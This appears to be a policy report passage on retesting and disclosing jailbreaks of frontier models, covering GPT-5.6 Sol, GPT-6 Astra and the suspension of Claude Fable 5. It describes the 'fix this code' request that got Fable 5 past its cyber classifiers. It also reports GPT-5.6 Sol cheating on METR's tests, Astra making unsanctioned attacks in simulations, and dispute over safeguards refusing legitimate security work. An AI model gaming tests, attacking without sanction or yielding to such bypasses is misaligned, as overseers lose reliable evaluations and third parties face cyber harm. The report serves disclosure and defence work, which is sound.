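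The testers of GPT-5.6 had longer than that. The private organisations got access on 3 June, 36 days before the general release. That was 23 days before OpenAI gave the model to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June, the date in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. OpenAI held this limited preview at the US government's request and kept testing during it. The system card doesn't give the dates of UK AISI's rounds.

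Suppose that one expert works eight hours a day and finds a universal jailbreak in six hours, on the first day. The developer takes the next two days to reproduce and repair it. In a five-day testing period, the expert has two days, or 16 hours, left to search again. Finding nothing in that time would not even show that the next jailbreak takes more than six hours to find on average, because that requires 18 hours on the constant-rate assumption. With five working weeks, the expert would have 176 hours left, and finding nothing in that time would be almost enough to support a claim that jailbreaks have become ten times harder to find.

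A larger team could search for more hours in the same few days, but it couldn't speed up the developer's repair. Each new jailbreak also requires another repair and retest, and UK AISI found new ones in every round. A short period also leaves no time to recover from problems such as the configuration issue that stopped UK AISI from checking GPT-5.5.

Retests compete with other work for testers' time. UK AISI also examined whether GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage safety research, how easily monitors could detect bad behaviour, and how the model behaved in cyber tests. SecureBio tested its biological abilities.

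A testing body can continue testing after release, and OpenAI says it remains committed to further testing of GPT-5.6 with UK AISI. Testers would then be attacking the version in use, but anyone else who finds a jailbreak can use it until it is fixed.

### GPT-6 Astra and the models that followed

OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release of its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, while it strengthened and tested the model's protections. Two days before the launch on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described regression testing, which means rerunning old attacks on a new version, to make sure that all the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods "remain covered".

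OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for most of the steps in a thorough retest. When OpenAI reran the old jailbreaks, it found "no material regressions". Cyber jailbreaks from earlier reports failed to produce a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Systematic variations on established attacks also failed. A search for new techniques then found more jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI added mitigations against these jailbreaks, which it said it was still testing.

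OpenAI tried many old jailbreaks and variations on established attacks, which gives the narrow claim wider support than the single CyberGym result for GPT-5.6. The new jailbreaks show that the broad claim still had limits. But OpenAI doesn't explain what would count as a "material" regression or a "qualifying" result, so an attack that produced useful advice but no working exploit might have counted as a failure. The company says it is working with others in the industry on a common system for rating jailbreaks, which would make such results easier to compare.

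Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. They had found some in GPT-5.6, if the same kind of attack counted in both tests, but OpenAI describes its criteria differently in the two cards and doesn't say how many hours the testers worked. The Astra card's section on jailbreak testing doesn't name any government body. The assurance there that old jailbreaks no longer work, including any that UK AISI had reported, comes from OpenAI.

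OpenAI does report one outside comparison of the two models. SecureBio tested both, with safeguards on, using one set of biological requests that it thought they should refuse and another that was harmless. Astra, the newer system, refused more of the first set (82.9%, against 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol) but also answered fewer of the harmless requests (95.3%, against 99%). SecureBio counted any answer without substance as a refusal, even when the system hadn't blocked it.

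Some evidence also suggests that the model itself, without its classifiers, resists attacks it wasn't trained on. OpenAI tested it on a fixed set of jailbreaks written by other AI models. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI had its attackers design the prompts to defeat earlier models. However, half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data. Even if Astra refused every prompt in the other half, it must have refused about 83% of this attacker's prompts. That supports a limited version of a broad claim about the model, at least for the kind of attacks that automated attackers write.

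On 22 September OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI says they have the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, the family in which UK AISI had expected testers to find more jailbreaks. The new models are harder to jailbreak on their own, and GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8% of the same cyber prompts. But at least one safeguard, GPT-5.6 Sol's activation classifiers, can't have carried over unchanged. These classifiers detect patterns inside the model as it writes, and OpenAI trains them separately for each model because those patterns differ. A tester who had verified a fix to the classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol would have to test it again on GPT-6 Sol.

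## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

OpenAI decided for itself when its repairs were good enough for release, but the US government made that decision for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In June 2026 it forced the model offline three days after launch because of a reported jailbreak, and it let the model return on 1 July. CAISI tested Anthropic's new safeguards before the return, but the only published figure for how well they work comes from Anthropic.

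### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with classifiers meant to block help with cyber-attacks. On the same day it gave trusted partners Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity work only. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

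Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a narrower way past them and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the method to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

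Accounts of what happened on 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and mentioned a "national security threat" without explaining it.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, in any country, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

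In the letter, Lutnick warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and Anthropic said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

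It is therefore unclear whether any government tester had reproduced the jailbreak by then. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked if his bureau had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were the job of other parts of the department, and named CAISI. An unnamed official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear the issue needed attention, which could have been before or after the letter.

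### What the government required

No published document sets out what Anthropic had to do to have the controls lifted, and the first demand is in dispute. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or remove the model, and that "Dario refused", according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

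Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass. If so, the officials were asking for something no developer has achieved.

The most informative account of the talks comes from an unnamed official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). According to this official, Anthropic wanted to prove that it had already resolved the problem and was only fine-tuning further changes. CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) said the changes weren't good enough, and Anthropic made more. Various agency heads then gradually gave their approval.

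If that is right, government experts rejected a fix that the developer considered finished. The voluntary arrangements described earlier give them no power to do this. But the official didn't say what was wrong with the fix. Amazon's request may still have worked, a variant of it may have worked, or the experts may have disliked the design without finding a new failure.

Mythos 5 came back first, on 26 June, when Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use it again. Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026) put the number at about 100. In his letter, Lutnick credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that it wasn't clear how the company had addressed the jailbreak concerns. The government had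 limited the danger by choosing who could use Mythos 5, and since that model has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, its return probably had little to do with any repair of Fable's classifiers.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, his letter lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. None of these refers to Amazon's jailbreak or to a test.

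Lutnick publicly based the withdrawal on an evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means that a product reaches someone who isn't supposed to have it. A better classifier may have influenced that evaluation, but the risk of diversion also depends on who can obtain the model and what else the company promises to do. In September, Lutnick told Axios that the administration now trusted Anthropic because "They've done what we asked" (*Lutnick*, 2026). The return of Fable 5 is good evidence that officials were satisfied, but not that a retest satisfied them.

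### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, the user is notified and the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. The company says that in the remaining cases the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

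This claim is narrow. Anthropic doesn't report how many cases it tried, whether a case means a new piece of code or another attempt on the same one, or any results for reworded requests. CyberScoop gave a different block rate, 99.9%, and the difference matters to an attacker who can try 100 times.

A government body probably retested the system. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That fits the unnamed official's account that CAISI rejected one set of changes before the government accepted another.

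The quoted judgement doesn't show what the comparison found. Anthropic's wording applies the praise to the old safeguards too, which had let Amazon's request through. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* applied it only to the new ones, which makes it sound more like a verdict on the fix. CAISI hasn't published its results, so outsiders don't know whether it ran Amazon's technique, how often the technique worked, or which build of the classifier it tested. Anthropic's post doesn't mention a retest by UK AISI.

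### Ordinary defensive work or a dangerous bypass

Anthropic gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist who runs Luta Security. She described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. It refused to review the code for security issues, but complied when they asked it to "fix this code" instead. The researchers then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs.

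Moussouris argues that this was not a bypass, because defenders need a model that can repair a bug, explain why the repair matters and write a test to confirm it. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls. Most had to rely on her description of the report, which she believed she was the only outside expert to have read. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, but she told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

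Officials considered the workaround much more serious, telling Fox Business that it gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. An administration official also told Axios that other companies' models weren't national security threats because they didn't exceed the level Mythos had set. On that view, a jailbreak that would be minor in a weaker model could be serious in Fable 5.

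Kahn explains that the request is hard to classify because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. An attacker could therefore submit someone else's code, ask for a repair and learn where the code is weak. The bookshop's assistant could have the same difficulty if a student submitted an essay that blames the butler and asked for corrections. Changing "butler" to "gardener" would correct the essay but also reveal the murderer.

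Anthropic's main evidence is a comparison with other models. It found that several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also obtained code from Fable 5 that showed how to exploit one vulnerability, which Anthropic's first statement did not mention. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could demonstrate the same exploit.

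This is strong evidence that Amazon's examples gave an attacker little new information. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because the examples were flaws that weaker models could find. The same three words might have led Fable 5 to reveal harder flaws that only a Mythos-class model could detect. Testers would have to check this by trying the technique on code whose flaws the weaker models miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos but doesn't describe such a test.

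Each side's view of the problem leads to a different meaning of "resolved":

| View | What was wrong | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The request got past a precautionary margin, where classifiers block work that is probably harmless | Blocking this technique nearly every time |
| Officials | The request gave access to Mythos-level abilities | Stopping any route to those abilities |
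| Moussouris | The safeguards refused legitimate security work in the first place | Lifting the controls and leaving the model able to fix code |

Anthropic blocks some requests it thinks are probably harmless, so that a dangerous request has to look very safe to get through. It set this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. By that standard, Amazon did find a vulnerability, because the safeguards refused one wording of a request but allowed another that produced much the same result. But a vulnerability in the safeguards may not add much risk.

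Anthropic admits that its repair, the new classifier, flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how many more. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris says this is the harm she predicted. How much the repair helps depends on whose view of the problem is right. If the concern was the flaws in Amazon's examples, it achieves little, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws. The repair makes more sense as protection against harder flaws that Opus would miss.

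Some of the government's concerns may have been unrelated to the classifier. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's launch. Anthropic had given Mythos to about 50 organisations that were not on a list the administration had approved, and officials suspected one of them of ties to China. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). If Chinese access was a reason for the controls, no change to Fable's safeguards could have resolved that concern.

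### The release of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol generally available eight days after Fable 5 returned, although UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention the two cases together and call Fable's an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak". At first sight, the government punished only the less serious failure.

A narrow jailbreak isn't always the less dangerous one, though. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria, in a framework it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The public facts support only a rough comparison:

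| Criterion | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain over existing tools | Small according to Anthropic, large according to officials | Help with long tasks such as developing exploits, but no published comparison with other tools |
| Breadth | One kind of task, on code the user supplies | Many kinds of prohibited cyber request |
| Ease of turning it into an attack | A three-word request, then several manual steps | Some jailbreaks kept working through long tasks |
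| Ease of obtaining the technique | Easy, and public within a week of launch | Often hours of work by experts with inside information |

GPT-5.6 Sol's jailbreaks are clearly broader, while Fable 5's is easier to obtain. The first criterion matters most to the dispute, and the two sides reach opposite conclusions on it for Fable 5.

Amazon's technique worked on a product that anyone could use, while UK AISI attacked versions that weren't yet public. OpenAI said that by launch it had worked to mitigate the specific jailbreaks the institute found. Fable's jailbreak was still unfixed when the government intervened, and officials believed that Anthropic was dismissing it.

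The procedure was different too. Anthropic had told the government several times when it would launch Fable 5 and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first. In early July, OpenAI was holding daily technical discussions about a wider release. The government therefore used a request, instead of an export-control letter, to restrict access to GPT-5.6 Sol before the public could use it.

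The two decisions would be consistent under a rule that a highly capable model may not stay in public use with a known, unrepaired jailbreak. But the government has published no such rule, and applying it to GPT-5.6 Sol would have meant relying on repairs that UK AISI hadn't publicly confirmed. If officials demanded guardrails that nobody could bypass, they didn't hold either company to that standard. Fable 5 returned with a block rate below 100%, and GPT-5.6 Sol launched while testers expected more jailbreaks.

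### A written condition for restoring access

The government and Anthropic could have avoided much of this uncertainty by agreeing in writing at the start on what would end the restrictions. The agreement would have needed five parts.

- **The failing behaviour.** "Fable 5 reveals security flaws" is too broad, because it covers every honest repair of insecure code. A better definition might be that Fable 5, when asked to fix code, finds flaws or writes exploits that a named set of public models can't. The two sides could then have measured the thing they disagreed about.
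- **The test.** Testers would run Amazon's requests on Amazon's code, with the old safeguards and then the new ones. They would add reworded requests, harder code that Anthropic hadn't seen, and a set of ordinary debugging jobs.
- **The pass mark.** To show with 95% confidence that the technique works less than 1% of the time, testers need 299 independent tries without a success, or 473 with one. The agreement would also limit the share of ordinary debugging jobs that the classifier may block.
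- **The tester.** The agreement would name CAISI, the NSA or both, and say who decides if they disagree. On 29 June, Capacity reported that the Pentagon and the NSA had yet to sign off on Fable 5's return. Nobody has explained whether their approval depended on a test.
- **The version.** A pass would apply to a particular model, classifier and threshold, on each product that uses them. Fable 5 returned first on Anthropic's own products, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. Anthropic also plans to refine the classifier so that it blocks fewer harmless requests. That could let Amazon's technique through again, so testers would have to repeat the test after each such change.

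The agreement would also have to cover what happens if someone finds another jailbreak. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's letter contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic has promised to let government partners independently test any new safeguards it builds after a significant jailbreak. The agreement could set a deadline for that test and let the model stay online in the meantime, unless the jailbreak exceeded an agreed level of severity.

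## What the public is told about fixed and unfixed vulnerabilities

Claude Fable 5's jailbreak became widely known because a government took the model offline. Outsiders hear of most other jailbreaks only if the developer mentions them in a system card, the testing body publishes its findings, or an independent researcher discloses them.

### Who writes the account

The system card is usually the fullest public account of a repair, and the developer controls its text and timing. OpenAI calls the safeguards section of its GPT-5.6 card a public summary of an internal report. That report contained further details that OpenAI considered unsuitable for publication, such as information useful to attackers. The company's Safety Advisory Group had the internal report when it made its recommendation on release.

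Readers can sometimes compare a developer's summary with the report it summarizes. In the same card, OpenAI links to a full report by METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often in its tests that the main result wasn't a robust measure of the model's abilities. OpenAI reports this finding and suggests that the cheating may reflect better instruction-following and training that made the model more persistent. Readers can check METR's report to see whether it agrees. OpenAI does not refer readers to a similar report on the jailbreaks that UK AISI found in the model.

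UK AISI could use its own blog to correct a developer's summary, and it may also influence the summary before publication. OpenAI had little reason of its own to write that the institute expected more jailbreaks, so the institute may have asked for that sentence, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the institute approved the passage. A public correction could be difficult if it depended on confidential facts. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, the institute said it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information.

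The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes unflattering findings about named models. In September 2026, it reported on its blog that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. But in its list of blog posts through 26 October 2026, AISI doesn't describe any as a retest of repaired safeguards. When Anthropic and OpenAI published their accounts of the 2025 collaborations, AISI put out a short notice that referred readers to the companies' posts and gave no findings of its own.

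In 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had reached the public internet during cyber tests run by outside organisations under conditions unlike ordinary use. The announcement linked to UK AISI's own account of what had happened in its tests. A developer and a testing body could also publish separate accounts of a repaired jailbreak.

Outside researchers can decide what to publish and when, unless they have signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). FAR.AI published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol within weeks of the model's launch. But a researcher who wants a developer's reward for finding a jailbreak usually has to sign an NDA first.

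### Four descriptions of a repair

In 2025, Anthropic listed five kinds of weakness and used the word "patched" for vulnerabilities of only one kind. The term comes from software and suggests that a flaw has been fixed. Anthropic also described the patched trick in a sentence, which it probably would not have done if it thought the trick still worked.

OpenAI wrote that all the private testers' findings on GPT-5.6 "were mitigated before launch". This statement covers every finding but gives little information about how well the mitigations worked, since it would still be true if an attack's success rate had fallen from 80% to 20%.

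OpenAI wrote that it "has worked to reproduce and mitigate" the jailbreaks that UK AISI reported in the same model, which would be true even if the work had failed. This wording differs from the sentence about the private testers, one section earlier. The difference may be an accident of drafting, or OpenAI may have been less sure of these repairs. In the card's introduction, OpenAI says that when people report jailbreaks, "we reproduce, mitigate and retest for them". It doesn't mention a retest in the passage on UK AISI, though it may have done one.

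The account of GPT-5.5 is the plainest of the four. OpenAI wrote that UK AISI was "unable to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration", so readers know that the testing body hadn't confirmed the fix, but not whether it worked. The card's assurance about jailbreaks from other outside campaigns covers only "verified high-severity" ones. This excludes medium-severity and unverified jailbreaks, and OpenAI doesn't say how many of those there were.

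| Wording | Claim it supports | Who checked the repair | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Patched" (Anthropic, 2025) | Narrow claim | No outside check reported | Version tested, number of tries, success rates |
| "Mitigated before launch" (private testers, GPT-5.6) | Weak narrow claim: the attacks work less well or do less harm | No repeat by the testers reported | Number of findings, and how much each repair achieved |
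| "Worked to reproduce and mitigate" (UK AISI, GPT-5.6) | Only that OpenAI tried to repair the jailbreaks | No check reported | The result, and whether UK AISI confirmed it |
| "Unable to verify" (UK AISI, GPT-5.5) | None | UK AISI tried but couldn't | The nature of the configuration issue, and any later retest |

None of the four supports a broad claim or a risk claim. A buyer who summarised any of them as "the government's testers found problems and the company fixed them" would go beyond the evidence.

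With a slightly longer sentence, OpenAI could have given the public more useful information without revealing how to attack the model. For example, it could have written, if it were true, that UK AISI had tried each reported jailbreak 300 times on the launch version and that none had worked.

### Why findings stay secret

The main reason for secrecy is that anyone who reads a description of a working jailbreak can learn how to use it. Attackers may also be getting faster. Kevin Curran, a professor of cyber security at Ulster University quoted in Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, warns that generative AI can quickly turn published demonstrations of software flaws into weapons. An attacker who already has a working jailbreak doesn't need that step.

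One developer's fix doesn't remove the danger if the same technique works on other companies' models. If UK AISI confirmed that OpenAI had blocked a jailbreak and then published the method, it might expose a competitor that didn't know about the jailbreak. Copies of open-weight models would stay exposed too.

Testers also see products that companies haven't announced. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes how the institute gave separate code names to each main company and each pre-release test, and limited information to staff who needed it. Much of the commercial reason for this secrecy disappears when the product launches. The institute also wants to keep its test methods confidential because it fears that people who knew them could manipulate the results. A developer could, for example, train a model on the exact questions.

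Some findings are too sensitive to share freely even with the developer. In the same post, AISI said it was still working out how to tell developers about results that might involve national security risks. A developer that received only part of such a report might have to fix the vulnerability without knowing exactly how the attack worked.

Finally, a testing body that depends on companies for voluntary access may not want to embarrass them. Outsiders can't tell how often a testing body keeps quiet for this reason, because none would announce it. UK AISI's posts about badly behaved models suggest that companies tolerate some criticism. They might object more to a post saying that a company had known about a serious jailbreak for four months and hadn't fixed it, because that would be a criticism of the company's conduct as well as its model.

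One compromise is to publish results without naming the models. In May 2024, the institute reported on five leading models, which it called red, purple, green, blue and yellow. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that outsiders didn't know which models they were, or whether the institute had tested the latest versions. Legislators could use such a report to learn how well the industry was doing, but it couldn't help a hospital choose a product.

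### The case for publishing

A hospital that knows about an unfixed vulnerability in an AI system can add its own filter, restrict which staff use the system, or buy a different system. It can't respond in these ways if the testers describe the vulnerability only in a private message to the developer. Ordinary users can't respond either, and legislators can't judge whether voluntary repair works without knowing how long vulnerabilities go unfixed.

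Publicity can also make companies more open. After the government forced Fable 5 offline, Anthropic set up a programme that lets anyone report cyber jailbreaks of that model without signing an NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) jailbreaks remains restricted. They think outside pressure explains the difference, since CBRN risks are no less severe than cyber risks.

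UK AISI has said publicly that it found universal jailbreaks in every system covered by its trends report, so attackers and buyers both learn little from hearing only that a jailbreak exists. They would learn more from how long it took to find, how much harm it could do, how long it stayed open and whether the repair held. Buyers need these details more, because they help in choosing a product but don't give attackers a method.

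OpenAI has publicly reported how quickly UK AISI jailbroke GPT-5.6 and that the institute expected to find more jailbreaks. It evidently judged that this warning would not help attackers much.

Publishing only the number of vulnerabilities would be misleading. Suppose one developer lets testers attack its system for 500 hours and they find five jailbreaks, while another allows 20 hours and they find one. The first system has five times as many published vulnerabilities, even though testers needed an average of 100 hours to find each jailbreak, compared with 20 for the second. A company could also improve its apparent record by refusing to be tested. Any public list therefore has to include how much testing each system received.

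### How software companies disclose flaws

In cybersecurity, the usual compromise between secrecy and publication is coordinated disclosure. A researcher reports a flaw privately to the company that makes the software, and they agree on an embargo period before the researcher publishes. The company writes a patch and sends it to customers. The researcher then publishes the finding, and customers can check whether their version is affected. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, embargoes traditionally lasted a few months, during which researchers could still tell other affected parties in private.

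When many companies use the same faulty code, a coordinator has to bring them together. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at the Software Engineering Institute has done this since 1988. It takes in reports and arranges repairs among the companies, none of which can alone suppress a finding indefinitely, and it publishes an advisory when the fixes are out.

UK AISI and the NCSC proposed adapting this system to AI safeguards in a joint post in September 2025. Rowe reports that they started from the NCSC's Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit, a guide to handling software flaws, and from UK AISI's experience of judging a public red-teaming contest. They suggested principles for safeguard bypass bounty programmes, which pay for reports of jailbreaks, and safeguard bypass disclosure programmes, which need only provide a way to send them.

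Infosecurity Magazine lists the main principles. The developer should define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success. It should review its own system and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique reference numbers and tools for copying and sharing a conversation. The two agencies warned that sorting reports could take a lot of work and that a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. They also said that a company without mature security processes might mishandle the reports it received.

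In these programmes, "disclosure" means telling the developer, not necessarily the public. UK AISI and the NCSC left open the question of how public such programmes should be, as a topic for research. They also asked how developers should mitigate the weaknesses people find, how to handle attacks that work on several models, and how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used.

### Missing channels and NDAs

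*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. It found that 36% offered no way to report a vulnerability and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Government bodies test far fewer companies than the study covered, and the companies they test supply only some of the AI products that hospitals and other organisations buy.

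Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe similar gaps among the leading developers. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have. SpaceXAI instead gives an email address for safety problems. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with screenshots of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Google directs users to the feedback buttons in its products, which let them flag a single bad answer but not describe a jailbreak method.

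OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for CBRN jailbreaks, but researchers have to apply and sign an NDA. Anthropic's NDA forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its consent. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. If a developer leaves a jailbreak unfixed for a year, the researcher who found it can't tell the public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the agreements generally prevent researchers from telling governments too, so UK AISI might never hear of weaknesses that researchers have already found.

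The developers also grade the severity of reported vulnerabilities themselves, often by rules they don't publish. They have a reason to give low grades, since admitting to a universal jailbreak damages their reputation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits makes companies reluctant to acknowledge reports at all. They cite legal scholars who warn that a written record of a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence".

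Their proposals for developers are fairly modest:

- An NDA could still cover full prompts and harmful answers. But once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed, researchers could describe their work in general terms. They could also tell governments, and other companies whose models have the same weakness.
- Developers would publish their rules for grading severity and let an independent expert hear appeals.
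- Reporting channels would stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm.
- Developers would regularly share jailbreaks and mitigations with each other, through the agreement that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has already arranged.

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would grade each report, tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set an embargo. After the embargo, it would publish how often testers jailbreak each model, how serious the jailbreaks are and how long repairs take. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. The tool is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to take part.

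Neither man is neutral, since both write partly from frustrating experience and Gleave's organisation tests models for developers and governments. But the quoted NDA terms support their main complaint. Their proposed clearinghouse would handle reports made after release, which leaves out most of the UK AISI findings discussed so far. A government body would have to submit its pre-release findings separately, perhaps on launch day.

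### When no complete patch exists

In software, a disclosure deadline pushes the company to fix a flaw. If the company doesn't, publishing the flaw lets customers switch off the faulty feature or stop using the program. The warning helps them because they are usually the people an attacker would harm.

With a jailbreak, the attacker is usually a user of the product, and the people at risk may never have heard of it. If the embargo expires and the researcher publishes the method, attackers can use it straight away. Potential victims, such as people who might be harmed by a biological weapon, can do almost nothing because they can't patch someone else's chatbot. A published deadline would still put pressure on the developer, but people who don't use the product would bear much of the risk.

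Agent hijacking is more like an ordinary software vulnerability. If OpenAI had been unable to stop CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, even a warning without technical details would have been useful, because users could have protected themselves by logging out of other websites.

A complete repair may also be impossible within any reasonable deadline. A developer can usually block the reported prompt quickly, but variants based on the same idea may still work. When a company announces that it has fixed a software flaw, the researcher normally treats the embargo as over. If a researcher did this after a model developer had blocked only the reported prompt, they might publish the idea while variants still worked.

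It can also be hard to decide what counts as a single AI vulnerability. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, flaws in machine-learning models are often harder to identify precisely than software flaws. Ten ways of disguising the same request might be one vulnerability or ten. If a developer counts them as one, it can't honestly report a fix until all ten fail, but if it counts them separately, it can report nine fixes while the tenth still works.

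Publishing a repaired flaw may be safer for an AI service than for ordinary software if the repair covers the weakness and no other model shares it, though both conditions are hard to confirm. Many software customers install patches late, so publication puts them at risk even after the company has repaired the flaw. OpenAI can change a classifier for all of its customers at once.

A deadline could still work if it required the testing body to say publicly, after 90 days for example, whether the developer had fixed a reported jailbreak, without explaining how the jailbreak worked. The developer would face some of the same pressure, and attackers would gain far less. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposed NDA terms would allow something similar, since they permit general descriptions but keep the prompts secret.

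It may sometimes be right to publish the method for exploiting an unfixed vulnerability. If a jailbreak is already circulating among attackers and the developer has ignored every report, secrecy mainly hides the problem from defenders. The testing body should decide case by case, because an automatic deadline can't take account of who already knows the method.

### A public record without the method

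A testing body could publish a short record for each vulnerability it reports. In the earlier bookshop example, the developer releases a new version after the tester's report about the murderer. The tester finds that her original request no longer works, but a few new disguises do.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference | BOOK-2026-014 |
| Date reported | 2 March 2026 |
| Affected versions | Assistant 2.3 and 2.4, on the website and in the phone app |
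| Severity | Medium according to the tester, low according to the developer. Works on most novels and needs no skill, but the harm is a spoiled ending |
| Status | Partly fixed in version 2.5, released 16 March |
| Retested by | The original tester, through an ordinary website account, on 20 March. Phone app not retested |
| Result | Reported attack: no successes in 300 tries. New variants: 3 of 40 worked. Ordinary questions: 196 of 200 answered, compared with 198 before the repair |
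| Next review | 20 June 2026, or after the next change to the model or its classifiers if that comes first |

The record leaves out bedtime stories. A customer can see that the assistant may still reveal an ending and that nobody has checked the phone app. An attacker learns that some disguise works but would still have to think of one that does.

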